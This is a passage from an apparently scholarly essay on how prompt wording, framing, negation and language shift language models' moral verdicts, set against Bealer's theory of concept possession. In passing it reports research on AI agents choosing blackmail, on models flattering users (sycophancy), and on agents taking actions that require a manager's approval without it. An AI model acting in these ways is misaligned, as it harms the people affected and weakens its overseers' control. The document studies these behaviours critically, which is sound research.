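This explanation of framing effects is the most promising, since readers without firm guidance from experience might well rely on the wording or the previous case. It also preserves a version of the approximation claim, because everyday verdicts, such as the one about the fifty dollars, may be as good as Bealer supposed. But unusualness can't be the whole problem, because Paul's story is odd and a clear majority at almost every site still agreed about it on the longer question. Philosophers also have a reason for choosing strange cases. In everyday life, an action that treats someone as a means is usually cruel and usually has bad results, so we can't use ordinary cases to work out which of these makes it wrong.

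## How language models' moral verdicts change with the prompt

A language model is a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People who judge two versions of a case may try to make their answers match, but researchers can give a model each version in a fresh conversation, with no record of the other, and repeat this thousands of times. Some researchers have done this with reworded accounts of ordinary quarrels instead of strange emergencies like the footbridge case.

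### How an audit works

Researchers who audit a model's moral verdicts keep the dilemma the same and change the prompt, the text the model receives. They compute the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same, as a person may when judging the same dilemma twice. Researchers therefore also measure self-disagreement, the share of cases in which a model gives different verdicts to the same prompt on repeated runs.

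The rate at which a model disagrees with itself over three runs overstates how many flips we should expect from chance. If a model gives its usual verdict on a dilemma nine times in ten, one new run will depart from that verdict 10 percent of the time, but at least one of three runs will differ from the others 27 percent of the time.

It also matters whether the model could reason before answering. Many recent models can first write out their reasoning at length, but researchers often switch this off, sometimes because it would interfere with their measurements.

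### Retelling a quarrel

On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) gave 2,939 of these posts from early 2025 to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The models could blame the writer, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. They had to give their verdict before explaining it, so they couldn't reason first. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote each post in eleven ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all of them kept the original conflict.

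In one post, a man says that caffeine gives his girlfriend severe anxiety. When she asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure and tried to nudge her out of it. She was upset and felt judged. The original post ends with him asking whether he was wrong to question her decision. Three of the models blamed nobody, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. In one altered version, he ends by saying, "I don't think I did anything wrong here." The three models that had blamed nobody now blamed him, and Claude's explanation called him "paternalistic".

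The new ending could matter a little, since a reader might think less of a man who has no doubts about himself, but what he did in the kitchen hasn't changed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva separate additions like this one, which might carry some information, from changes that should make no difference.

| Change to the post | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| A trivial detail | A conversation now happens over breakfast | 6.9% |
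| An extra irrelevant sentence | The weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
| The writer claims to be in the right | The new ending of the tea story | 11.0% |
| The writer admits to a habit | It isn't the first time he or she has reacted this way | 12.1% |
| First person, without the forum's language | "Am I at fault?" replaces the forum's usual question | 21.3% |
| Third person | "I" becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |

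Taken together, the surface edits, such as the one about the weather, changed 7.5 percent of verdicts. Additions meant to sway the model changed 10.8 percent, and the two changes of viewpoint changed 24.3 percent. Over three runs, models disagreed with themselves between 3.9 percent (GPT-4.1) and 13.4 percent (DeepSeek V3) of the time.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the surface edits changed verdicts little more often than chance would. That is plausible for DeepSeek but not for GPT-4.1. If a model's verdict varies between two options, the chance that one new run differs from the majority of three earlier runs is between a third and two thirds of the model's self-disagreement rate. For GPT-4.1 that chance is at most 2.6 percent, but surface edits changed 7.3 percent of its verdicts, so a few of them apparently depended on details like the weather.

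Much of the large effect of viewpoint may come from a change of vocabulary. The original posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version changed the story only by removing references to the forum, yet it still flipped 21.3 percent of verdicts. Putting the story in the third person raised the flip rate by only another six points. The researchers had also changed the question and the answers on offer, from whether the writer was "the asshole" to whether he or she was "in the wrong". Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is in the wrong, but few people would call him an asshole. This study can't separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of changing the story.

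Fifty-eight percent of the flips changed whether the model blamed the writer at all. Verdicts that nobody was at fault flipped most often, and verdicts that the other person was at fault flipped least. The paper gives both 30 and 54 percent as the flip rate for no-fault verdicts, so the exact rate is unclear. Rewording most often changed a model's verdict on posts where the verdict had also varied when the prompt stayed the same. This resembles the finding that framing affects people less when they hold strong views.

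When writers claimed to have done nothing wrong, the share of verdicts blaming them alone rose by 1.9 percentage points, so the models weren't simply telling writers what they wanted to hear. A sentence reporting that other people blamed the writer had a larger effect, of 4.3 points.

### Changing the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the posts the same and changed the instructions. In one format the model gave its verdict and then explained it, and in another it explained first. A third format put the instructions in the system prompt, a separate message that developers usually use for standing instructions. On a sample of 1,200 texts, any two formats produced the same verdict only 67.6 percent of the time on average.

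The researchers conclude that the format affects verdicts more than any of their changes to the stories. But the 1,200 texts include an unusually large share of difficult cases, because they were chosen to make each of the four main verdicts equally common. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other person, which is the most stable verdict. Most of the texts in the sample were also rewritten versions. On the sample's 100 original posts, switching between two of the formats changed between 22 and 28 percent of verdicts, close to the effect of the viewpoint changes on the full collection.

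A model can give the same verdict on repeated runs of one prompt and still change that verdict when the prompt changes. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the four models, with the same verdict on all three runs for 96.1 percent of posts. But when the instructions moved to the system prompt, 39 percent of its verdicts on the 100 original posts changed, compared with 11 percent for Claude 3.7.

In a fourth format, the models received only the post and could reply freely. The share of replies that put the blame on the writer fell to 9.2 percent, from 38.2 percent when the models had to give a verdict first. Another model sorted these replies into the five verdicts, but it agreed with human readers only about half the time. It was much better at telling whether a reply blamed the writer at all, so the fall in blame is probably real, though the exact figure may be wrong. Many people ask chatbots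 for advice in roughly this way, without providing a list of verdicts.

In an earlier study, *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) wrote that previous conclusions about the moral judgments of language models "cannot be upheld". This is a fair warning about any study that used a single prompt, but it seems too strong for cases like the posts in which the other person was plainly to blame, since those verdicts mostly stayed the same after rewriting.

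### "Should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. They followed the story with either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store", and had the models agree or disagree before giving their reasons. They ran each version 30 times.

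The researchers counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as support for the act. Across all the dilemmas, support among four small models that anyone can download (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 3 4B, Granite 3.3 2B and Phi-4-mini) rose from 24 to 77 percent when the proposal said "should not" instead of "should". Among eight American commercial models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, it rose from 25 to 34 percent. Among four Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-8B), it fell from 37 to 21 percent.

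The 77 percent figure means that the small models agreed with "should not" only 23 percent of the time, but they had also agreed with "should" only 24 percent of the time. They mostly answered "disagree" to either wording, so their answers are useless as moral judgments and don't show support for robbery.

The American models' answers are harder to explain this way. In the robbery case, their apparent support went from 40 to 98 percent. However, the prompt did not specify what the models should agree or disagree with. A model that answers "disagree" after reading that the man should not rob the store may be rejecting the robbery rather than the advice against it.

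Two people read 198 of the answers along with their reasons, and their findings support this explanation. Of the 102 answers that the simple count treated as support, 39 weren't, and in 25 of those the model's reasons opposed the act. After correcting for this, Elkins and Chun estimate that support across all the models fell from 34 percent for "should" to 26 percent for "should not", whereas the uncorrected average rose from about 28 to 42 percent. The corrected estimates come from a small sample and may hide opposite changes in different models. But the simple count badly overestimates how often a "not" led the models to approve of acts like robbery.

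Randomness in how the models choose words doesn't explain the remaining instability. When the researchers set some of the models to always choose the most probable word, those models' answers depended on the prompt's wording at least as much as before.

### Comparing models with people

The small models' tendency to disagree resembles a bias found earlier in larger models. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, none of which had a built-in reasoning mode. The first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans.

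When a dilemma set a moral rule against the greater good, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Psychologists call this preference omission bias. Whether it is a mistake is partly a philosophical question, because many people think harming someone is worse than failing to help.

A second study, with 490 people, repeated this result and also found a bias that is harder to defend. Cheung and colleagues found that the models, apart from GPT-4o, tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, a tendency people did not show. The phrasing of the question therefore affected which act these models recommended. If the only options are to report a colleague or keep quiet, answering "no" to "Should I report my colleague?" means keeping quiet, but answering "no" to "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" means reporting. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in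 AI's moral advice*, the models also showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas, where people showed neither.

Models aren't always more sensitive to framing than people are. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) describes a test of GPT-3, a much older model, on versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. GPT-3 chose the gamble 45 percent of the time when the prompt described lives saved and 74 percent of the time when it described deaths. This gap of 29 percentage points is smaller than the 50-point gap among people in the original experiment. The comparison is loose, because the GPT-3 figures average over several different chances of rescue, and the model's training text probably included discussions of the problem.

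The larger audits don't show whether people or models give more consistent verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't test their rewritten posts on people, so we don't know how many human verdicts would have flipped.

### Do the choices form a ranking?

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for moral judgments that no consistent ranking could fit. They tested five models with reasoning switched off: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. For example, a model might judge that making civilians watch soldiers die is worse than destroying an ally's tank, that destroying the tank is worse than destroying a religious site, and that destroying the site is worse than making the civilians watch. No ranking from worst to least bad fits all three judgments.

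The researchers described seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, and asked each model which was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs. They repeated the test at six levels of severity, with each pair in both orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer, so they didn't need repeated runs.

A set passed the weak test if a single ranking predicted the more probable answer, or a tie, for every pair. Of the 60 sets, 36 passed. A model that chose at random would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts, so the choices had some structure. The strict test required a probability of at least 90 percent for every choice that the ranking predicted. Only eight sets passed, six of them from GPT-5.2. A third test allowed a model to switch between several rankings, and 13 sets passed it.

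The more damaging result is that the order of the descriptions affected the models' judgments. Each model judged the same pairs at each severity level, once in each order. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the descriptions changed either the ranking or the inconsistencies that prevented a ranking. At one severity level, Grok ranked physical harm first among the seven wrongs in one order and second from last in the other. Order alone can even produce a perfectly consistent ranking. If a fixed list determined which description came first in every pair, a model that always picked the first description would rank the wrongs in the list's order, and swapping the descriptions would reverse the ranking.

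The count of 26 may make the models look worse than they are, because it includes a ranking in which only two neighbouring wrongs changed places. In eight of the 30 comparisons, the swap changed whether the choices passed the weak test. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest, with no change at three of its six severity levels.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models seemed to have a sensible ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the individual sets, and Wasson and colleagues call it an artefact of averaging. That may be too harsh. Averaging over both orders is a standard way to cancel a preference for the first option, and it could reveal a weak underlying ranking, although a user who asks one question would see only a single answer.

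### When the verdict ought to change

A good judge should respond to some changes in a story. Someone who refuses to kill a kidnapper to free a group of hostages might reasonably feel differently if the hostages are her own family. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) made such changes to 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. Some versions spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, some described the victims' suffering vividly, and some replaced strangers with family or friends.

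The researchers tested 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, with reasoning turned off. Most became between 5 and 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. A preference for one format can't easily explain this increase, because the researchers averaged over three ways of asking the question and both orders of the answers.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the same changes also made people more willing to break the rule. The shift was 12.2 points when the victims were close to them, 10.5 when the story was vivid, and 8.3 when it spelled out the benefits. Most models showed the opposite pattern, responding most to the benefits. A model could agree with people about the original dilemmas and still respond differently to the changes, so a test with only one version of each dilemma would miss this difference.

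Retelling a story can also slant it without adding a fact, though it is hard to tell where slanting ends and changing the facts begins. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) retold moral dilemmas to favour whichever option a model hadn't chosen. This flipped 33 to 43 percent of verdicts from three small models with no built-in reasoning mode (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). Plain paraphrases flipped only 12 to 14 percent. But in one of the retellings, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which no longer tells the reader that the ideology is harmful. The paraphrases are therefore better evidence of how much wording alone matters.

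Pressure from other people is different, because "most people disagree with you" gives no reason why the answer is wrong. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) added claims to the prompts that experts or a majority favoured one answer. They tested nine older models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and seven from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. In the main test, the models answered without first writing out any reasoning.

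On factual questions, the models switched from a wrong answer 40.2 percent of the time when pressed toward the right one, and from a right answer 31.8 percent of the time when pressed toward a wrong one. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8 and 37.1 percent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad.

Their data can't support that conclusion. Before the researchers applied any pressure, the models chose the answer the test counted as right on only 50.3 percent of the two-option moral questions. Even GPT-4o scored only 48.6 percent. If the models' own answers are unrelated to the official ones, "towards the right answer" and "away from it" are arbitrary labels, and the two rates should be about equal however well the models judge. The fault could lie with the models, the official answers, or the way the researchers turned the questions into two-way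 choices.

Some models changed their moral answers far more easily than others. GPT-4o mini did so more than 60 percent of the time in either direction, whereas GPT-4o did so about 13 to 15 percent.

### Asking in another language

Giving one model the same dilemma in several languages is the nearest counterpart to a cross-cultural survey. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) was an early attempt, using self-driving car dilemmas from the Moral Machine. Each model's preferences, including Llama 3's, varied with the language and sometimes differed sharply from people's.

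*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open-weight models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and found that their moral verdicts varied substantially between languages. The models generally matched human judgments best in English, even when the judgments came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of the other languages. This gives little support to the idea that models pick up the moral outlook of the people who write in each language. A model that had absorbed Chinese moral views from Chinese text should have matched Chinese judgments better in Chinese.

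The reasoning behind the verdicts varied less than the verdicts did. In five of the six languages, the models relied mainly on the consequences of actions, and the values they linked with each language seldom matched those of its speakers. Changing the language therefore seems to be more like changing the wording than changing the culture. Some models may also understand stories less well in languages other than English.

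These explanations are hard to separate because, as *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out, most studies either change the language of both the story and the reasoning or change only the language of the story. If a model gives an odd verdict in Hindi, it may have misread the Hindi story, or it may judge differently when it reasons in Hindi. Researchers could find out which by having it reason in English about the Hindi story, and then in Hindi about an English version.

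### Does reasoning first help?

Most of these results come from models that answered immediately, so they may not apply well to models that work through a case before answering. The evidence on whether they do is mixed.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated part of their audit with four models that reason before answering: o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and a version of Claude with extended thinking. On the sample of 1,200 texts, 19.4 percent of these models' verdicts flipped overall, ranging from 17.2 percent for o3-mini to 22.9 percent for QwQ-32B. The overall rate is slightly below the 22 to 28 percent for the other models when only the format of the instructions changed. But the two figures come from different models and sets of texts, so the gap may not be due to reasoning.

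The researchers also examined 9,831 of the reasoning traces that three of these models wrote. In 45.8 percent of them, the model checked its conclusion against the story or considered another reading. For texts where a model did this in all three formats, its verdicts matched across formats 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent for texts where it did so in none.

Difficult cases probably cause both the second thoughts and the less stable verdicts. When one model checked its conclusion on a text, the others usually did too, which suggests that the text prompted the checking. Similarly, doctors order more tests for puzzling patients and disagree more about them, but the tests don't cause the disagreement. The result does show that a model's reasoning can look careful even when its verdict is unstable.

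Other comparisons are fairer because they switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Elkins and Chun scored how much a model's answers depend on wording, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (a complete reversal). Grok 4.1 scored 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it, though the margins of error overlap. Sauter and Schirmer found that reasoning only marginally changed how models responded to context, but the changes in context were morally relevant, so there was no reason to want reasoning to eliminate the response. When Kim and Flanigan had their older models reason briefly before answering, the models changed their answers under pressure more often, in both directions.

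*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers the newest models in any of these studies, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, at different reasoning settings. One component of Claude Opus 5's bias went from −0.32 with reasoning off to 0.02 with reasoning at its maximum, which is too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-5.5 had only small biases even without reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini improved less, and one component was still 0.12 at its highest reasoning setting.

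This suggests that the tendency to answer "no", which was strong in 2024 models, occurs mainly in quick answers and small models. It doesn't show whether the same models would change their verdicts if someone retold the tea story or moved the instructions to the system prompt. None of the studies described here tested the most capable models available in October 2026.

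## What prompt sensitivity shows about a model's grasp of moral concepts

In the audit of Reddit quarrels, three models cleared a man of blame for nudging his girlfriend away from a cup of tea, then blamed him when the story ended differently. Such a reversal can make it seem that a model doesn't know what wrongness is, and Bealer's theory suggests a way to argue that it doesn't.

1. If someone determinately possesses the concept of wrongness, her verdicts about what wrongness is could settle, so that better thinking conditions would no longer change them.
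2. Language models' verdicts about whether people act wrongly change when the prompt changes in ways that have nothing to do with the act.
3. So the models' verdicts haven't settled.
4. So the models don't determinately possess the concept of wrongness.

The first step loosely paraphrases Bealer, and the second comes from the audits. Bealer's papers are older than these models and the auditors don't use his terms, so the last two steps are an attempt to connect the first two. But some auditors draw conclusions about as strong as this argument's. Elkins and Chun ask whether answers that change with the phrasing are "judgments at all". In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) suggest that agents built on language models aren't yet the kind of thing that can meaningfully be aligned with human values.

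### Verdicts that haven't settled yet

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because determinate possession requires that verdicts *could* settle, and a flip shows only that they haven't. Bealer's student changed his mind about whether −3 is prime, and Bealer took the way he changed it as a sign that he understood the concept. The definition also concerns general claims about what wrongness is, which a flip on one story might not affect.

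Bealer makes this gap very wide, because the better conditions need only be possible in the broadest sense, even if the laws of nature rule them out. In one version of his example about the diarist who has never seen grey, every attempt to enable her to see it, with drugs, electrodes or surgery, ends in coma and death. He says she could still fully understand her colour word, as long as in some possible situation she, or someone in the same position, would see grey and classify it correctly. No test of an actual model can rule out such a possibility.

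If every improvement counted, the gap would let us credit almost anything with a grasp of moral concepts, even a pocket calculator, since enough improvements could enable it to reason about morality. But Bealer requires the thinker to understand the question in the same way throughout. Giving a model more time to reason is therefore a fairer test than training it further, because extra time leaves the trained network unchanged. If the model's verdicts became stable after further training, we couldn't easily tell whether it was thinking better with a concept it already had or had acquired a new one.

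Prompt sensitivity could still support a more modest argument. If a model's verdicts kept changing with irrelevant wording, no matter how long it reasoned or how many cases it compared, that would be good evidence, though not proof, that it didn't fully understand wrongness. The cause of the changes therefore affects what we can conclude about its understanding.

### Five explanations of one flip

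The tea story originally ends with the man asking whether he was wrong, and the altered version ends with him saying that he wasn't.

The models may only partly understand blame. They may have learned that defensive people often turn out to be at fault without learning what makes an act wrong. Or they may understand blame but have judged poorly because they had to give a verdict before writing any reasoning. The verdict may also have flipped by chance. The new ending may have changed the question from whether the nudge was wrong to whether this man deserves a telling-off, or changed the model's role from sympathetic friend to judge. Training may also have taught the models to tell users what they like to hear.

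Three experiments would help distinguish these explanations: letting the model reason for longer, showing it both endings together, and telling it that only the ending has changed. The predictions in the table are inferences from the explanations, not published results.

| Cause of the flip | Longer reasoning | Both endings together | Told that only the ending changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial understanding | The flip remains | Verdicts differ, or match on either side unpredictably | The model treats the ending as a reason why the nudge was wrong |
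| Poor conditions | The flip mostly disappears | Verdicts match, on the side that longer reasoning favours | The model sets the ending aside |
| Chance | Over many runs, both endings get the same mix of verdicts | Verdicts differ no more than for two copies of one ending | No effect |
| Changed question or role | The flip remains, and the reasoning discusses the man's attitude or adopts a different tone | Verdicts differ if each ending raises its own question | Verdicts match once the model knows which question to answer and in what role |
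| Pleasing the user | The flip remains | The verdict follows whatever the user seems to want | The verdict follows any hint about which answer the user prefers |

Chance is the easiest explanation to check, because researchers can run both versions many times, but Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each altered version only once per model. Of the 26 flips they counted on the tea story, 24 moved the man from blameless to blamed. That looks too lopsided for chance, but a verdict that starts at "blameless" can't move much in the other direction.

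Simple sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, explains this result poorly, because a sycophantic model would have cleared the man who said he had done nothing wrong. A subtler version fits better, because a man who ends with an anxious question may seem to want reassurance, and "nobody is at fault" provides it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also cite evidence of sycophancy from Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found that models affirmed conflicting moral views in nearly half of such quarrels when the researchers framed them in opposite ways.

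In their explanations, Claude called the man "paternalistic", Qwen called him "judgmental and unsupportive", and DeepSeek said that he had tried to influence his girlfriend's decision instead of respecting her autonomy. These criticisms apply equally to the original story, since he nudged her in both versions. The ending seems to have determined whether such criticisms outweighed other considerations. Even someone who understands a concept can be swayed like this in a borderline case, just as someone who knows what "bald" means may waver about a man with thinning hair.

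But the models wrote these explanations after giving their verdicts, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard them as rationalisations. A model's stated reasons should therefore count for less in these tests than whether its verdict changes.

Borderline cases account for many of the flips across the audit, and we would expect a competent judge to be most consistent in clear cases. But the most stable verdict, that the other person was at fault, was also the most common, so a program that had only learned to side with the writer by default would also be stable on that verdict.

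There is better evidence that prompts change the role a model plays. Without instructions to judge, the models tended to offer support and practical advice, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the structured format leads them to act as moral judges. Libert and colleagues cite an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which an AI agent could blackmail someone. Calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name had a larger effect on how often it chose blackmail than removing the explicit conflict over its goals did. Whether the agent has a name doesn't affect how wrong blackmail is, so it is hard to explain this result as a change in the model's moral assessment of blackmail.

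Changes of question or role can't explain every shift in models' moral judgments. Oh and Demberg found that the judgments shifted when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)", which changes neither the question nor, presumably, the role.

Models change some of their verdicts because they answer under poor conditions, such as too little reasoning. Longer reasoning removed one of Claude Opus 5's biases and seems to have made Grok 4.1 less sensitive to wording. But the four reasoning models in the Reddit audit still changed about a fifth of their verdicts.

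No one seems to have tested models with both wordings together. Elkins and Chun recommend asking a question both ways and flagging any conflict, but they list this remedy as untested. Matching answers would be weak evidence, because a model that has just written one verdict may repeat it only because consistent text is common. Swapping the order of the two versions and checking whether the model still reaches the same verdict would be more informative.

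### Ruling out chance

Libert and colleagues gave nine frontier models simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site where a chemical is leaking. An engineer asks it to enter a code that would start an emergency intervention, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. They wrote five wordings of the story for each of five levels of harm, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, and ran each of the 25 versions 100 times.

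In the most extreme case across three such jobs, rewording alone took a model from almost always choosing an action to almost never choosing it, a difference of 99 percentage points. Chance can't produce a gap that large in 100 runs, and a plain paraphrase gives the model no obvious hint about what the user wants to hear.

The result is weaker evidence of a poor grasp of moral concepts than it sounds. It is the largest shift they found, not a typical one, and they designed the jobs so that both choices were morally defensible. A model that correctly treated both as permissible would still have to pick one, and neither choice would be wrong even if the wording determined which one it picked.

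Their test of how models respond to increasing harm is harder to answer in this way. A model can sensibly wait for approval when the leak is small and intervene when it threatens a school, but it makes much less sense to intervene over a small leak, wait over a larger one, and intervene again over one that is larger still. Libert and colleagues combined this test with three others, for paraphrases, near-random choices, and choices that everyone involved would reject. None of the nine models behaved coherently across all three jobs, and doing well in one job didn't predict doing well in another.

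### Does the same argument apply to people?

Wording also changes philosophers' choices in the disease problem, and the order of cases changes ethicists' verdicts on trolley problems. Hardly anyone concludes from this that ethicists lack the concept of wrongness, so one might argue that framing effects don't show that models lack it either.

This parity argument is right that changing a verdict when the wording changes doesn't by itself prove a lack of moral concepts. But framing effects only slightly weaken the plentiful other evidence that people have moral concepts. People recognise new kinds of wrongdoing, feel guilty about what they have done, and often change a verdict when they notice that it conflicts with another. The same behaviour is weaker evidence in a model, because a model trained on human writing would talk like someone with moral concepts whether or not it had any. The parity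 argument therefore answers one objection to the claim that models have moral concepts without supporting the claim itself.

Joshua May has argued that framing effects don't undermine most human moral beliefs. But according to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, he doesn't believe that current AI systems have moral competence. These views are consistent if the case for crediting people with understanding is much stronger to begin with than the case for crediting AI systems with it.

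The parity argument gains little if models show the same framing effects as people. *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models, now long out of date, were like people in accepting a sacrifice more readily when it was impersonal, as in the switch case, than when it was personal, as in the footbridge case. Those models may have judged cases somewhat as people do, but a program that merely imitated human writing would reproduce human inconsistencies too.

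Someone could also accept the parity and conclude that people don't determinately possess moral concepts either. Bealer left that possibility open.

The published studies don't establish that models are much less stable than people, as critics of the parity argument may claim. Wasson and colleagues say that whether framing and order effects are larger in models "remains unsettled", and Elkins and Chun didn't test any people for comparison. The published percentages are also easy to misread. A 47-point shift in philosophers' choices means that at least 47 percent of them would have chosen differently under the other wording, while a 99-point shift over 100 runs of one model means that a single judge changed its verdict. A person whose answer depended entirely on the wording would show a 100-point shift if we could erase her memory and ask her repeatedly. A fair comparison would measure how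 often one person and one model change their verdicts across the same set of stories.

### Missing the word "not"

Failures on negation look like a clearer difference between models and people. Anyone who takes a side on the robbery should agree with exactly one of "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store", so over many runs a model's rates of agreement with the two should add up to 100 percent. Across Elkins and Chun's 14 dilemmas, they added up to 92 percent for the American models, 116 percent for the Chinese models, and 46 percent for the four small models. Someone who thinks an act is permissible but not required could reject both statements, but only one of the 198 answers checked by hand took that view.

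Elkins and Chun suggest that a word like "rob" triggers a response that doesn't account for the "not". They doubt that simple sycophancy is the cause, because a model that just agreed with the user would have agreed that the man should not rob the store. They can't rule out subtler sycophancy, in which the model responds to the sympathetic description of a desperate father.

A model that misreads "not" may still understand "wrong". In 26 of the 198 answers, the model's reasons contradicted its verdict, and 21 of those answers came from the small models. If a person ticked the wrong box and then wrote a sensible comment underneath, we would assume that she knew what she thought of robbery and had made a mistake with the form. But a model that regularly missed the "not" could hardly understand wrongness, since calling an act wrong implies that one should not do it. This objection may apply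 to the smallest models. It is weaker for most of the larger ones, though the group's average can obscure exceptions such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which depended more on the wording of the proposals than one of the four small models did.

### Who is answering?

If a person gives two conflicting answers, both are theirs, and we can ask which one they stand by. A model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint, so it is less clear that anyone holds the views it expresses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as one of three problems that Haas and colleagues identified for tests of models' moral competence.

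Settings can also change how a trained network behaves. Libert and colleagues found that changing only the setting for how randomly a model chooses its words could shift its rate of violations by up to 48 percentage points. They therefore tested each model together with its instructions, tools and settings, and say that one network can produce agents with different levels of moral competence. On that view, it may only make sense to ask whether a particular agent, rather than the network, possesses the concept of wrongness.

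A defender could reply that each role the model plays has consistent views, and that its answers flip when it switches roles. Wasson and colleagues tested whether sets of choices fit a mixture of rankings, and most sets failed. But the test assumes that the mixture stays the same for every choice in a set. If the wording of each question affected which role the model played, its choices could fail the test even if every role had a consistent ranking.

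Some variation might be desirable. Wasson and colleagues report that Haas and colleagues want models with many users to accommodate several sets of moral commitments instead of one. Such a model could reasonably give different answers to people from different moral traditions, but it still shouldn't change its answer because of an irrelevant detail in the prompt, such as a mention of the weather.

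### Steady answers without understanding

A model whose moral verdicts never changed when a prompt was reworded might still not understand wrongness, since a program that answers "wrong" to every question is just as consistent. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) makes a similar point about decisions in general.

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues, including May and researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. As UAB Reporter explains it, performance is giving morally appropriate answers, and competence is giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A student who has memorised the answers to an ethics exam may perform well without being competent. For models, Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem, because it is hard to tell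 whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training text.

Models' training data probably includes the standard moral test questions and people's discussions of them, so Haas and colleagues want new questions that a model can't have memorised. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a complicated family tree. They also want researchers to change relevant and irrelevant details separately. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A model that condemned every lie would give the same answer whatever the day, but it would wrongly condemn the lie about the party.

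Other researchers agree that consistency isn't enough. Libert and colleagues consider coherent behaviour a minimum requirement for alignment rather than the goal. Wasson and colleagues point out that a process with no moral content could produce a consistent ranking.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, therefore score how well models identify, weigh and combine the morally relevant features of a case, using ethicists as the standard. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers and argue that evaluations should put less weight on accurate verdicts and more on consistency and the quality of the reasoning. This is an improvement, but a model can imitate good reasoning as well as good verdicts. Researchers also disagree about how well current models do. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) disputes a benchmark behind some recent pessimistic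 conclusions.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that Haas and colleagues took the distinction between competence and performance from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Linguists often use it to excuse mistakes, since a tired speaker may garble a long sentence even though she knows the grammar. Haas and colleagues use it mainly to discount successes, but it can also excuse models' mistakes. The gap between competence and performance is much the same as the gap between steps 3 and 4.

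Prompt sensitivity is more direct evidence against a model's moral competence than against its determinate possession of moral concepts. Determinate possession depends on what a thinker could settle in better conditions, while competence depends on what their answers actually respond to. If adding a sentence about the weather to a prompt changes a model's verdict, and the change isn't due to chance, the model was responding to something irrelevant on that occasion. By the same standard, framing effects are evidence against people's competence in the cases where they occur.

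### Answers without intuitions

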